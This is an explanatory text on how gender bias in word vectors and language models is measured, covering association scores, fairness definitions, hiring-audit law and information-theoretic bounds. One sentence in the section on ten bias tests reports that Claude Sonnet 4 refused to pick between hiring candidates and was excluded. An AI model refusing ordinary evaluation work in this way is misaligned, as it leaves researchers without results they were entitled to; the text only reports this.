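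Pictures are harder to control than words. A photograph of a man may resemble one of an office because of his suit or the lighting, and a cosine between whole pictures cannot separate the effect of these from that of his gender. iGPT's completions of partial pictures give more direct evidence. When Steed and Caliskan gave the model photographs of people cropped below the neck, 43% of the completions for men showed a suit or other work clothes, while 53% of those for women showed a bikini or a low-cut top.

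Aka and colleagues compared PMI scores for photo labels, favoured normalised PMI, and used these scores to examine an image classifier's predictions. Their method needs only the labels the classifier assigns to each photograph, not the classifier's vectors. Suppose it labels 10,000 photographs and assigns *woman* to 3,000, *man* to 4,000 and *bicycle* to 500. If 100 photographs have both *woman* and *bicycle*, against 150 expected by chance, the normalised PMI is log(100/150) / -log(0.01) = -0.09. If 300 have both *man* and *bicycle*, against 200 expected by chance, it is log(300/200) / -log(0.03) = 0.12. The gap of about 0.20 means that the classifier associates bicycles more with men than with women.

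The method's main advantage for a dataset with millions of pictures is that nobody has to check the labels by hand. Without such a check, however, the gap may exist because more of the men in the photographs really were on bicycles, or because the classifier missed bicycles next to women. Only the second is an error that differs by gender, and finding it requires correct labels for at least a sample of the photographs.

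## What discrimination means and how it is measured directly

Discrimination concerns the treatment of people, which association scores don't measure because they describe a text or a model. Measuring discrimination directly has to start from decisions, such as which applicants a hospital's program put forward for interview. There are several ways to compare those decisions between groups, and a program can do well on one comparison and badly on another.

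### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American law against discrimination at work, covers two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional, as when a manager rejects an engineer because she is a woman. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. A minimum height for engineers, for example, applies to everyone but excludes more women than men. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that the job requires it.

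Disparate impact is usually the more relevant kind of discrimination for software, since developers rarely instruct a program to reject women. Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that a program that scores résumés must measure what the job requires, as any other screening method must. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII.

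The usual first check for disparate impact is the ratio of selection rates. If 30% of the women who apply get an interview and 50% of the men do, the ratio is 0.6. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb. If an employer selects 4 of 10 women and 6 of 10 men, the ratio is 0.67, but a difference of two people could easily be chance. If a large employer selects 4,500 of 10,000 women and 5,000 of 10,000 men, the ratio is 0.90, although chance would almost never produce such a gap. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions.

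The federal government now opposes this approach. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid liability for unequal outcomes. The opinion is not a court ruling, and AGG's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* notes that it leaves Title VII and earlier judgments unchanged, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves.

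The EEOC has since asked the White House to review its proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that a disparate-impact case is on its way to the Supreme Court. The four-fifths rule may therefore lose its official status, though anyone can still calculate the ratio.

### What New York and the European Union require

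New York City applies the ratio to hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023.

DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. If the tool selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Auditors do this by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

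In one of the rule's examples, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.98. The tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.79, the lowest of any combined group. Selecting one more would raise it to 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, such as this one.

The median can also be the wrong cutoff for comparing groups. If an employer interviews only the top 5% of scorers, it may interview hardly any women even if women and men are equally likely to score above the median.

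DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the official guidance, requires auditors to use records of real applicants and allows test data only when there are too few records. Auditors may not infer anyone's race or sex. An employer therefore cannot meet the requirement with a WEAT score, which involves no applicants. The law sets no pass mark and does not require employers to stop using a tool that does badly, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

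The law is also narrow, covering a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. *Null Compliance* (2024) notes that the audits measure only disparate impact, and only by race and gender. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that enforcement was "ineffective". WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) expects the department to become more aggressive in general.

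The EU AI Act treats systems for recruitment, promotion and dismissal as high-risk. It requires their developers to examine training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps against any they find, but it sets no ratio like New York's. These duties do not apply yet. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for these systems.

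The amendments that postponed the duties also make some bias checks easier. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. Comparing the selection rates of ethnic groups, for example, requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to.

### Outcome gaps

Researchers use a wider range of measures than the law does. In the formulas below, A is the applicant's group, Y is 1 if the applicant is qualified, and D is 1 if the system selects the applicant. Each gap is the difference between two groups' values.

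| Measure | Value for each group | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate gap | Share of applicants whom the system selects | P(D = 1 given A) |
| True-positive-rate gap | Share of qualified applicants whom it selects | P(D = 1 given A and Y = 1) |
| False-positive-rate gap | Share of unqualified applicants whom it selects | P(D = 1 given A and Y = 0) |
| Precision gap | Share of selected applicants who are qualified | P(Y = 1 given A and D = 1) |

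Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues call the measure based on true-positive rates "equality of opportunity" and the one based on precision "predictive parity". A system meets each standard when the corresponding gap is zero.

Suppose that 100 women and 100 men apply to the hospital for engineering jobs, and that 40 of the women and 60 of the men are qualified. The program produces these results:

| | Women | Men |
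|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 32 of 40 | 48 of 60 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 6 of 60 | 4 of 40 |
| Selection rate | 38% | 52% |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 84% | 92% |

The ratio of selection rates is 38/52 = 0.73, which fails the four-fifths rule. Yet a qualified woman has the same chance of selection as a qualified man, so the program meets equality of opportunity. Judged by precision, the program could even seem lenient towards women, since 16% of the women it selects are unqualified, compared with 8% of the men.

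The program has no flaw whose repair would make all these measures agree. If b is the share of a group that is qualified, and TPR and FPR are its true-positive and false-positive rates, then

precision = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 - b))

When two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different values of b, their precision must differ, unless the system selects no unqualified applicants or no qualified ones. An employer therefore has to decide which gap matters most. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues give the hiring example of a system that wrongly rejects more qualified women than qualified men. They consider both false positives and false negatives harmful in hate-speech detection, because the former censor harmless posts and the latter leave abuse online.

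True-positive rates and precision also depend on a reliable record of who is qualified. The hospital can observe how well people do the job only if it hired them. If it counts anyone its managers would have hired as qualified, a program can have equal true-positive rates for men and women and still reproduce the managers' preference for men. Selection rates do not require a record of who is qualified, but they cannot show whether a difference comes from the applicants' qualifications or from the program.

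Another approach is to submit the same application twice, changing only the name, and see whether the decision changes. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested employers this way, and researchers now do the same with language models. Researchers don't need to know who is qualified, because both applicants have the same qualifications.

Opposite effects in a name-swap test can cancel out. If a program favours the woman's name in 10 of 100 pairs and the man's name in another 10, the net effect is zero, even though the name changed the outcome in 20 pairs. A name swap also misses everything else in a résumé that is related to gender, such as a career break or a women's college. The hospital's program could ignore names and still have a selection ratio of 0.73. Name swaps are therefore closer to a test for disparate treatment, while selection ratios are closer to a test for disparate impact.

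When a system deals with many occupations, researchers have to combine the gaps. Orgad and colleagues add up the absolute gaps and also calculate the correlation, across occupations, between the gap and the percentage of women. The correlation shows whether the system's errors follow the existing division of labour, but like WEAT's effect size, it can be close to its maximum even when the gaps are tiny.

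Measuring discrimination under any of these definitions requires data on decisions, together with either information about real applicants or matched applications. None of the definitions includes a cosine, a PMI or a probe's accuracy. A WEAT score is computed without any data on decisions or applicants, so it could at most predict an outcome gap, and experiments are needed to test whether it does.

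### When the association is the harm

People can object to stereotyped vectors as a representational harm, without basing their case on hiring. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which system behaviours are harmful, how, to whom and why.

Suppose a thesaurus program uses cosines to suggest related words and offers *hysterical* to someone who looks up *woman*. As with the translation from Turkish, the output itself is the evidence of harm. A WEAT score would still be only a rough guide to that harm, because it averages over whole lists of words and does not show which words a user would see.

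Measuring outcome gaps can miss representational harm, since a system with no outcome gaps may still portray people in a demeaning way. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only classifiers and that text-generating systems might show representational harm better.

### Ten tests that rank models differently

Direct measurements of a system's behaviour can give inconsistent results. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten bias tests on ten language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Mistral Large. The tests contained 268 questions about 40 occupations, and the researchers asked every model each question three times.

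The tests measure quite different behaviour. In one, the model chooses between two equally good candidates. WinoBias tests which person in a sentence the model takes *he* or *she* to mean. Marked Personas analyses the model's descriptions of imaginary people, and Discrim-Eval swaps names in yes-or-no decisions. Guey and colleagues converted the results to a common scale, on which a positive score means the model favoured men or matched a stereotype and a negative score means it favoured women.

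| Model | Marked Personas | WinoBias | Forced hiring choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.16 | 0.11 | -0.62 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.56 | 0.18 | -0.83 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.55 | 0.45 | -0.35 |
| Mistral Large | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Average of all models tested | 0.57 | 0.27 | -0.37 |

Mistral Large has the highest score of the ten models on the first two tests but shows no overall preference in the hiring test. GPT-5.2 has the lowest score on Marked Personas and strongly favours women in hiring. Models thus tend to follow stereotypes when they write freely or interpret a pronoun, and to favour women when they have to pick a candidate. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose a candidate, so the researchers left it out of the rankings.

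Eight of the ten tests detected bias. In the other two, the models nearly always gave neutral answers. To compare how the eight tests ranked the models, Guey and colleagues used Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. W was 0.07, while random rankings would give 0.12 on average. With so few models and tests, this result rules out strong agreement but not weak agreement.

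The count of eight probably overstates the evidence of bias. Guey and colleagues averaged the absolute values of the models' scores, which gives a result above zero even if the answers vary at random. When they resampled each test's questions, the test's overall direction stayed the same at least 95% of the time for five of the tests, but only about half the time for Discrim-Eval, where large effects on individual questions cancelled out.

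Guey and colleagues checked whether the rankings disagreed only because the ten models were too similar for tests of 12 to 40 questions to tell apart. They ran six of the tests on six older or smaller models. With all sixteen models, some tests became more consistent. For example, the reliability of Marked Personas rose from 0.39 to 0.71. But the rankings from different tests still did not agree, even among the six weaker models alone (W = 0.11). Guey and colleagues conclude that the tests probably measure different things, though they do not regard this as proven.

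The researchers repeated the comparison for social class and age. The tests again ranked the models differently on class, and in the hiring test the models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. The rankings for age agreed somewhat (W = 0.32), but the agreement was no longer significant once the researchers left out tests with little variation between models.

These results give buyers reason not to rely on a single bias test when choosing a model. They are less of a problem for New York's audits, which calculate selection rates from a particular tool's decisions about real applicants. They also complicate attempts to validate association scores, because a score that predicts which pronoun a model will choose may not predict which job applicants it will favor.

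## Whether the scores measure associations reliably

Inferring discrimination from a bias score first requires that the score measure a real association. That association should persist when a researcher retrains the vectors, uses another formula or picks other words to represent men and women. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (Du, Fang and Nguyen, 2021) treats consistency under each of these three changes as a separate kind of reliability, much as psychologists do with questionnaires.

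### The choice of words

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) reversed WEAT results by changing only the attribute words. *Door* scored as more male than *curtain* when the attribute words were *masculine* and *feminine*, but as more female when they were *man* and *woman*. *Dog* scored as more male than *cat* with *masculine* and *feminine*, but as more female with *manly* and *womanly*. The effect size was 2.0 in every case, even though the difference between *dog* and *cat* with *manly* and *womanly* was only 0.001.

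With one target word on each side, the effect size can only be 2 or -2 and the p-value only 0 or 0.5. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe the results for *door* as highly significant, but a p-value of 0 here means only that the difference was positive. The changes of direction are still a problem. Longer word lists make it less likely that one odd word decides the result, but they don't rule this out, as Sutton and colleagues found with the career and family test.

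In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected the word lists, called seeds, that earlier studies had used, and recorded where they came from and why they were chosen. Using three collections of English text, they identified social biases and linguistic features in the seeds that can affect a score. For example, names such as *Donna* and *Kevin* suggest an age and a social class as well as a gender. Researchers also often reuse seeds from studies of different material. Antoniak and Mimno want researchers to document and evaluate their seeds, which would let readers spot a doubtful choice but would not establish which list is right.

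### RIPA

Ethayarajh and colleagues also object to WEAT's use of the cosine. They call a word neutral between *she* and *he* if it has the same co-occurrence statistic, such as PMI, with both. If skip-gram vectors reproduce the PMIs exactly, a neutral word has the same dot product with *she* as with *he*. But the cosine divides each dot product by the length of the pronoun's vector, which depends on how common the pronoun is. So unless *she* and *he* are equally common, WEAT shows a neutral word as associated with one of them more than the other.

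For example, let *door* be (1, 0), *she* (12, 9) and *he* (12, 16). The dot product of *door* with each pronoun is 12, so *door* is neutral by that measure. The pronouns' vectors have lengths of 15 and 20, so the cosines are 0.8 and 0.6. By cosine, *door* seems as female as *nurse* did in the first such example.

Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. This is true of neutral words, for which any error is an overestimate, but if a word does lean male, the difference in vector length could just as easily hide the association. They add that the problem often goes unnoticed with gender, because words like *man* and *woman* are about equally common. Pronouns are less balanced, with *he* appearing 11.8 million times and *she* 3.5 million times in the Wikipedia text that Valentini and colleagues used to study word frequency.

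Their replacement for WEAT is the relational inner product association (RIPA). For a single pair of words x and y,

RIPA(w) = w · (x - y) / |x - y|

When there are several word pairs, RIPA uses the first principal component of their differences, as Bolukbasi and colleagues do for their gender direction. *Door* has a RIPA of 0 because *she* - *he* is (0, -7). If the vectors reproduce the PMIs exactly, RIPA equals log [p(w|x) / p(w|y)] times a constant that depends on the pair. The logarithm is the PMI bias score, so researchers can compare an association in the vectors with the same association in the text.

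Ethayarajh and colleagues made this comparison for skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, using ten gender pairs. The table shows the average strength of association, regardless of direction.

| Words | In the text | In the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 164 words from gender-appropriate analogies, such as *queen* | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| 68 words from stereotyped analogies, such as *nurse* | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 200 other words, chosen at random | 0.13 | 0.12 |

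*Nurse* leaned female by 0.19 in the text and by 1.05 in the vectors, while *doctor* leaned slightly female in both. Training seems to strengthen existing stereotypes without making most other words more gendered. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the increase to second-order association, because *nurse* shares many neighbours with female words. But they may have overestimated the increase, because they took their stereotyped words from analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues had generated from word vectors, so the list over-represents words that look especially gendered in vectors.

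RIPA corrects for unequal lengths, but its scores still depend on the choice of words, because different pairs give similar results only if their difference vectors are similar. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, found that scores built on gendered pairs are not robust. RIPA also needs attribute words that come in pairs, which is one reason *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) does not use it for indirect stereotypes. The pleasant and unpleasant words in WEAT's race tests also do not form natural pairs.

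Whether a dot product is better than a cosine also depends on the application. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* points out that some programs, such as those that group similar documents, use cosines directly. If unequal word frequencies move *door* closer to *she*, such a program will treat the two words as more similar, so the cosine describes the program's behaviour better than RIPA does.

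### Word frequency

Valentini and colleagues tested whether frequency alone can produce a gender association. They shuffled all the words in Wikipedia five times and trained new vectors on each version. Every word kept its frequency but had random neighbours, so no word should have been more associated with one gender than the other.

With both skip-gram and GloVe, cosine scores leaned more male for more common words. The lean was large for words with more than about 10,000 occurrences, while rare words leaned female in GloVe. Valentini and colleagues suggest that the scores reflect the difference in frequency between male and female words. PMI scores leaned slightly male but did not show this pattern with frequency.

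In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022), Valentini, Sosa and colleagues deleted random sentences containing *he* from Wikipedia until only about 10,000 of the word's nearly 12 million occurrences remained. The remaining sentences used *he* in the same way as before, so an ideal score would not have changed much. Once *he* was rare enough, however, *war* and *battle* had a stronger female association than *hostess* in GloVe, and *lioness* could score as more male than *wrestler*. In fastText, every word had a female association.

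The researchers found similar distortions for ethnicity, measured with *african* and *european*, and for wealth, measured with *rich* and *poor*. Changing the training settings did not remove the problem. Similarity in shuffled text depended on frequency under all 78 combinations they tried.

In ordinary Wikipedia text, *he* is about three times as common as *she*, but the deletion made it more than 300 times rarer. Reversals as extreme as that of *war* are therefore unlikely in practice. Smaller distortions could still matter when a study compares common job titles with rare ones, or texts from different periods. They may partly explain why occupations with equal numbers of men and women leaned male in Garg's historical vectors.

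Valentini and colleagues think the results favor PMI, despite its other limits. A researcher who needs cosines can at least repeat the shuffling test to see how much of an association remains in random text.

### Comparing one model with another

Many researchers use WEAT to rank models or to check whether an attempt to remove bias has worked. *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) sets two conditions for such uses. A score should have the same maximum and minimum in every model, and it should indicate no bias only if every target word is equally close to all groups. WEAT's effect size meets the first condition, since it always lies between -2 and 2, but not the second. The association score for a single word, s(w, A, B), meets only the second.

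A fixed range does not make effect sizes a good basis for ranking models. The table shows invented associations for eight jobs. A positive number means the job is closer to male words.

| | Male-stereotyped jobs | Female-stereotyped jobs | Difference between means | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.15, 0.15, 0.01, 0.01 | -0.15, -0.15, -0.01, -0.01 | 0.16 | 1.51 |
| Model B | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, -0.01 | -0.05, -0.05, -0.05, 0.01 | 0.07 | 1.61 |

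In model A, every male-stereotyped job is closer to male words than any female-stereotyped job is. Model B has one exception in each list, and the difference between the two lists' means is less than half as large. But its effect size is higher, because the associations within each list are more alike relative to that difference. Schröder and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, where one selection of jobs separated more clearly by gender than a larger selection but had a lower effect size.

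The effect size can also be zero when there is bias, for example if each list contains one job that leans strongly male and one neutral job. WEAT, like SEAT, can therefore detect a stereotype but not rule one out.

*Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* proposes a different score, Scoring Association Means of Word Embeddings (SAME). Let m be the average vector of the male words and f that of the female words, after scaling each word's vector to length 1. The largest possible value of s(w, A, B) is the distance between m and f. A model that places male and female words close together can therefore have only small associations. SAME divides by this distance:

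SAME(w) = s(w, A, B) / |m - f| = cos(w, m - f)

For a list of words, SAME is the average of the absolute values of the words' bias scores. Two variants separate different kinds of bias. The skew is the plain average of the scores, which shows whether the whole list leans towards one group. The stereotype score is their standard deviation, which shows how much the scores vary between words.

In the first example, with *she* at (4, 3) and *he* at (3, 4), the distance between the scaled pronouns is 0.283. *Nurse* has an association of -0.2, so its SAME is -0.71, and *engineer*'s is 0.71. The list's SAME and stereotype score are both 0.71, and its skew is 0. Direct bias is also 0.71, because the two formulas give the same result with one gender pair. With more pairs, SAME averages the words while direct bias uses a principal component.

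Schröder and colleagues report that the distance between male and female averages ranges from 0.198 in DistilRoBERTa to 5.206 in XLNet, another language model. The averages of vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so the researchers must have left XLNet's vectors unscaled. The figures probably exaggerate how much the scale of WEAT's single-word associations varies between models.

Even SAME scores are not fully comparable across models. Two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.05 in 300 dimensions but about 0.03 in 768, the number of dimensions in BERT's base version. The same score can therefore be further above chance in one model than in another.

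### BERT models with known skews

Bias scores are hard to check because nobody knows their correct values. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* describes an experiment that avoids this problem by training known gender associations into BERT.

The researchers assigned each of 258 occupations a random share of male pronouns, for example 60% for *nurse*. They put the occupations into 30 template sentences, such as "the nurse enjoyed his lunch", chose the pronouns according to these shares, and trained BERT to fill them in. The average male share ranged from 25% to 75% across the datasets, and the standard deviation between occupations from 10 to 35 percentage points. They trained five models for each of the 66 combinations of average and standard deviation, 330 in total.

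The researchers checked that a model had learned the shares in the training data by having it fill in pronouns in 20 new templates. They required its probabilities to match those shares with an R² above 0.7. They then computed cosine scores for the occupations.

| Score for single occupations | Average R² with the trained shares | Variation between models trained on the same shares |
|---|---|---|
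| SAME | about 0.4 | 0.12 |
| WEAT association | about 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Direct bias | about 0.1 | 0.31 |
| MAC | about 0 | not reported |

SAME and the WEAT association have the same R² because, within one model, they differ only by a constant factor. Both recovered the shares well in some models and poorly in others. The researchers suggest that some models may store the associations in a form that cosines do not capture. A cosine score can thus miss much of an association that clearly affects which pronouns a model produces.

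Direct bias did worse because it uses a principal component as its gender direction. In models where it performed much worse than SAME, that direction was about 18 degrees from the simple average, compared with 11 degrees in models where the two performed similarly. Schröder and colleagues later found that in ordinary BERT, two unusual word pairs out of 25 largely determined the principal component.

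The researchers also compared scores for the whole list of occupations with the model's pronoun probabilities. SAME's stereotype variant best tracked how much these probabilities differed between occupations. Only its skew variant was significantly related to the average lean towards one gender, and that relation was weak (R² of 0.21).

WEAT was the least stable measure when the researchers used a random half of the occupations. Its effect size changed by an average of 4% of its range, compared with 0.2% for SAME. MAC changed least, by 0.1%, but it had not recovered the trained shares, so a stable score can still measure the wrong thing.

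### How far the scores agree

Scores with similar formulas agree closely when they use the same vectors and words, as Garg's distances and cosines did. Scores for contextual models agree much less. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021), a survey of such scores, found that they varied with the template sentences and with which of a model's vectors the researcher used. Tan and Celis had also found that the choice of vectors affected the results.

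Scores conflict especially clearly when researchers try to remove bias from word vectors. Bommasani and Liang (2024), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, examined eight methods for doing this. Every method lowered the score that its inventors had used, but seven of the eight raised the score that Bommasani and Liang had designed. This disagreement does not show which score is right, but it does show that a lower score is weak evidence of less bias if the method was designed to lower that score.

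### Bias as distance from a reference

Bommasani and Liang think that bias scores need a clearer definition of bias. They define social bias as the divergence between a concept's observed associations with social groups and a set of reference associations. The reference might be an even split, the makeup of the workforce or a model's training text, and the researcher has to state which. The score is

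bias = sum over groups of |p - p₀|

where p is a group's share of the observed associations and p₀ is its share in the reference.

For text, Bommasani and Liang count three-sentence passages that associate an occupation with one group. Suppose 80 passages associate *nurse* with women and 40 with men, giving shares of 67% and 33%. The text then associates nursing too strongly with women relative to an even split, with a bias of 0.33, but not strongly enough relative to a workforce that is 90% female, with a bias of 0.47.

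For static vectors, the score uses the cosines between a word's vector and each group's average vector. *Nurse*, with cosines of 0.8 and 0.6, gets shares of 57% and 43%, a bias of 0.14 relative to an even split. These shares are hard to compare with a workforce because they are percentages of the sum of two cosines, not of people. The method also works poorly when vectors point in nearly the same direction. Cosines of 0.998 and 0.996 give a bias of only 0.001, so a contextual model can get a low score just because all its cosines are high.

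To decide whether their scores deserve trust, Bommasani and Liang adapted eight criteria from the social sciences.

| Criterion | What they checked |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Whether strongly stereotyped occupations lean the expected way |
| Content validity | Whether the formula matches the definition of bias |
| Convergent validity | Whether automatic counts agree with people's readings of a text |
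| Predictive validity | Whether the score tracks employment figures |
| Hypothesis validity | Whether the score helps to answer research questions |
| Consequential validity | Whether use of the score has good effects |
| Agreement between annotators | Whether five people classify 40 passages in the same way |
| Sensitivity | Whether results survive changes to word lists and formulas |

The scores did well, but some of the tests were easier to pass than others. Bommasani and Liang built the formula from their definition, so it was bound to match. Their evidence that the scores had good effects was that HELM, a language-model benchmark that Liang also worked on, had adopted them. For convergent validity, they could not compare their scores with earlier ones because they did not trust any of the earlier scores enough.

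The tests with outside evidence are more informative. The annotators agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement. The stereotyped occupations all leaned toward the expected gender except *librarian*, which leaned male in scores based on Wikipedia. Bommasani and Liang explain that most librarians mentioned in Wikipedia held prominent posts, such as Librarian of Congress, that historically went mostly to men.

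Bommasani and Liang compared bias scores with employment data for 104 occupations from the American census. They compared scores from word2vec vectors for each decade of the twentieth century with employment in that decade, and scores from recent vectors with the 2010 figures. All the scores used the same word lists, so any differences between them came from the formulas. Their score was significantly correlated with employment in every case. Direct bias and RIPA often were not, and MAC was either uncorrelated or strongly anti-correlated.

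Bommasani and Liang attribute the poor results of direct bias and RIPA to their use of a principal component, because scores that use simple averages did better. The experiment with retrained BERT models also suggests that direct bias has this weakness. RIPA may therefore be a worse guide to employment than WEAT, even if its theoretical basis is sounder. MAC failed both the employment test and the BERT test, which is a strong reason not to use it. The explanation for its failure is simpler, as it does not contrast the groups with each other.

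Bommasani and Liang also used their scores to test whether training a language model amplifies gender bias. They chose GPT-2 because its training text, weights and a large sample of its output were public. According to their scores, the vectors in its last layer were more biased than the training text, and the 250,000 texts it had generated were marginally less biased.

The comparison between the two kinds of text is more reliable than the comparison with the vectors, because Bommasani and Liang used the same automatic count for both kinds of text. For the vectors, they trained a probe to recognise whether a passage associated an occupation with women or men, and this change of method may explain part of the apparent amplification. If the amplification is real, a score for GPT-2's vectors would overstate the gender bias in the model's writing. However, Bommasani and Liang warn that associations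 missing from the generated text could still affect the model's behaviour after it is fine-tuned for another task.

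## Why an association in the vectors need not reach the decision

Even if a score is reliable and the vector for *engineer* really does lie closer to male words, the inference to discrimination requires a second step, showing that a program built on the vectors uses this association when it handles a case. Whether it does depends on the program as well as the vectors, and some algebra is enough to show how much the association in the vectors can differ from its effect on the program's decisions.

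### Programs that add up weighted numbers

A linear classifier multiplies each number in an applicant's vector z by a weight, adds the results, and selects everyone whose total exceeds a cutoff. With w as the list of weights, the total is w · z. A group's average total is w times the group's average vector. If f is the average vector of the women and m that of the men, then

gap in average totals = w · (f - m)

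The gap is zero if w is perpendicular to f - m. For a given length of w, the gap is largest if w points in the same direction as f - m or in the opposite direction.

Suppose that each of the hospital's vectors contains only two numbers, one for gender and one for skill, and that women and men are equally skilled. In the table, the association is the average woman's cosine with the gender axis minus the average man's.

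| Average woman | Average man | Association | Weights | Gap, women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | (-1, 5) | 0.39 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 5) | (-1, 5) | 0.39 | (-1, 1) | -2 |
| (100, 5) | (-100, 5) | 2.00 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (0.01, 5) | (-0.01, 5) | 0.004 | (-100, 1) | -2 |

Even the maximum association, 2.00, does no harm if the program gives gender no weight, and an association of only 0.004 produces the same gap as before if the weight is -100. Weights that extreme are unusual because most training methods penalise large ones, so a very small difference between the groups is harder to exploit in practice than in the algebra.

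The difference f - m includes every number in the vector, even those that no bias score examines. If the skill number partly reflects unbroken employment, women might average 4.5 on it and men 5. The program with weights (0, 1) would then score women 0.5 lower on average without using the gender number.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that every linear score has the same average for both groups if and only if the groups' average vectors are identical. If they are identical, their difference, f - m, is zero, and so is its product with any weights. If they differ in even one number, a program that uses only that number will give the groups different average scores. WEAT does not check this condition, which concerns the vectors of applicants, because it compares lists of words.

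Equal averages do not guarantee equal selection rates. If every woman scores 5 while half the men score 3 and half score 7, both groups average 5, but a cutoff of 6 selects half the men and no women.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives a condition that does limit the gap in selection rates. If there are equal numbers of women and men, and no linear probe can guess gender with an accuracy more than ε above chance, then the selection rates of any linear yes-or-no classifier differ by at most 2ε. (The paper gives 4ε because it adds the gap in rejection rates.) The limit holds because the classifier's decision can itself serve as a probe. In the example with the cutoff of 6, guessing "man" for everyone selected and "woman" for everyone rejected is right 75% of the time, which is 25 points above chance, or half the 50-point gap in selection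 rates.

A linear classifier that sorts people into more than two categories can separate women from men even when a linear probe can't. Suppose half the women are at (1, 1) and half at (-1, -1), while half the men are at (1, -1) and half at (-1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), and a logistic-regression probe, the usual linear kind, can do no better than give everyone a 50% chance of being a woman. Yet a linear classifier that assigns a different job to each corner would never put a woman and a man in the same job.

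Ravfogel and colleagues took BERT's vectors for short biographies and removed the gender information that linear probes could find. They then trained classifiers with four to eight categories to reveal gender, and the output of these classifiers recovered almost all of that information. In a separate test with pairs of professions, yes-or-no classifiers trained to predict the profession revealed much less. The experiment therefore shows that removing the information linear probes can find doesn't guarantee that a classifier's output will hide gender, but it doesn't show that an ordinary job classifier would reveal gender to the same extent.

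### A ceiling from mutual information

Mutual information gives a limit that covers programs of every kind, linear or not. Let A be an applicant's gender, Z the vector and D the decision. If the decision depends on gender only through the vector, then

I(A; D) ≤ I(A; Z)

A calculation on the vector can lose information about gender but cannot add any, a result known as the data-processing inequality. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) uses this result to prove the rule, mentioned earlier, that selection rates must be equal when the vectors contain no information about gender.

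When the vectors contain some information, a further step is needed to relate the amount of information to selection rates. In *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) proved that a limit on I(A; Z) also limits the gap in selection rates for any program that works from the vectors. They point out that earlier researchers had relied on the inequality without taking this step.

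A shorter argument gives a tighter limit. Let π be the share of applicants who are women and Δ the gap in selection rates. The women's rate differs from the overall rate by (1 - π)Δ, and the men's by πΔ. The mutual information between gender and decision is the average, over the applicants, of the divergence between their group's rate and the overall rate. Pinsker's inequality states that two rates that differ by x have a divergence of at least 2x², measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One bit is 0.69 nats. Therefore

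I(A; D) ≥ π × 2(1 - π)²Δ² + (1 - π) × 2π²Δ² = 2π(1 - π)Δ²

and, since I(A; Z) is at least as large as I(A; D),

Δ ≤ √(I(A; Z) / (2π(1 - π)))

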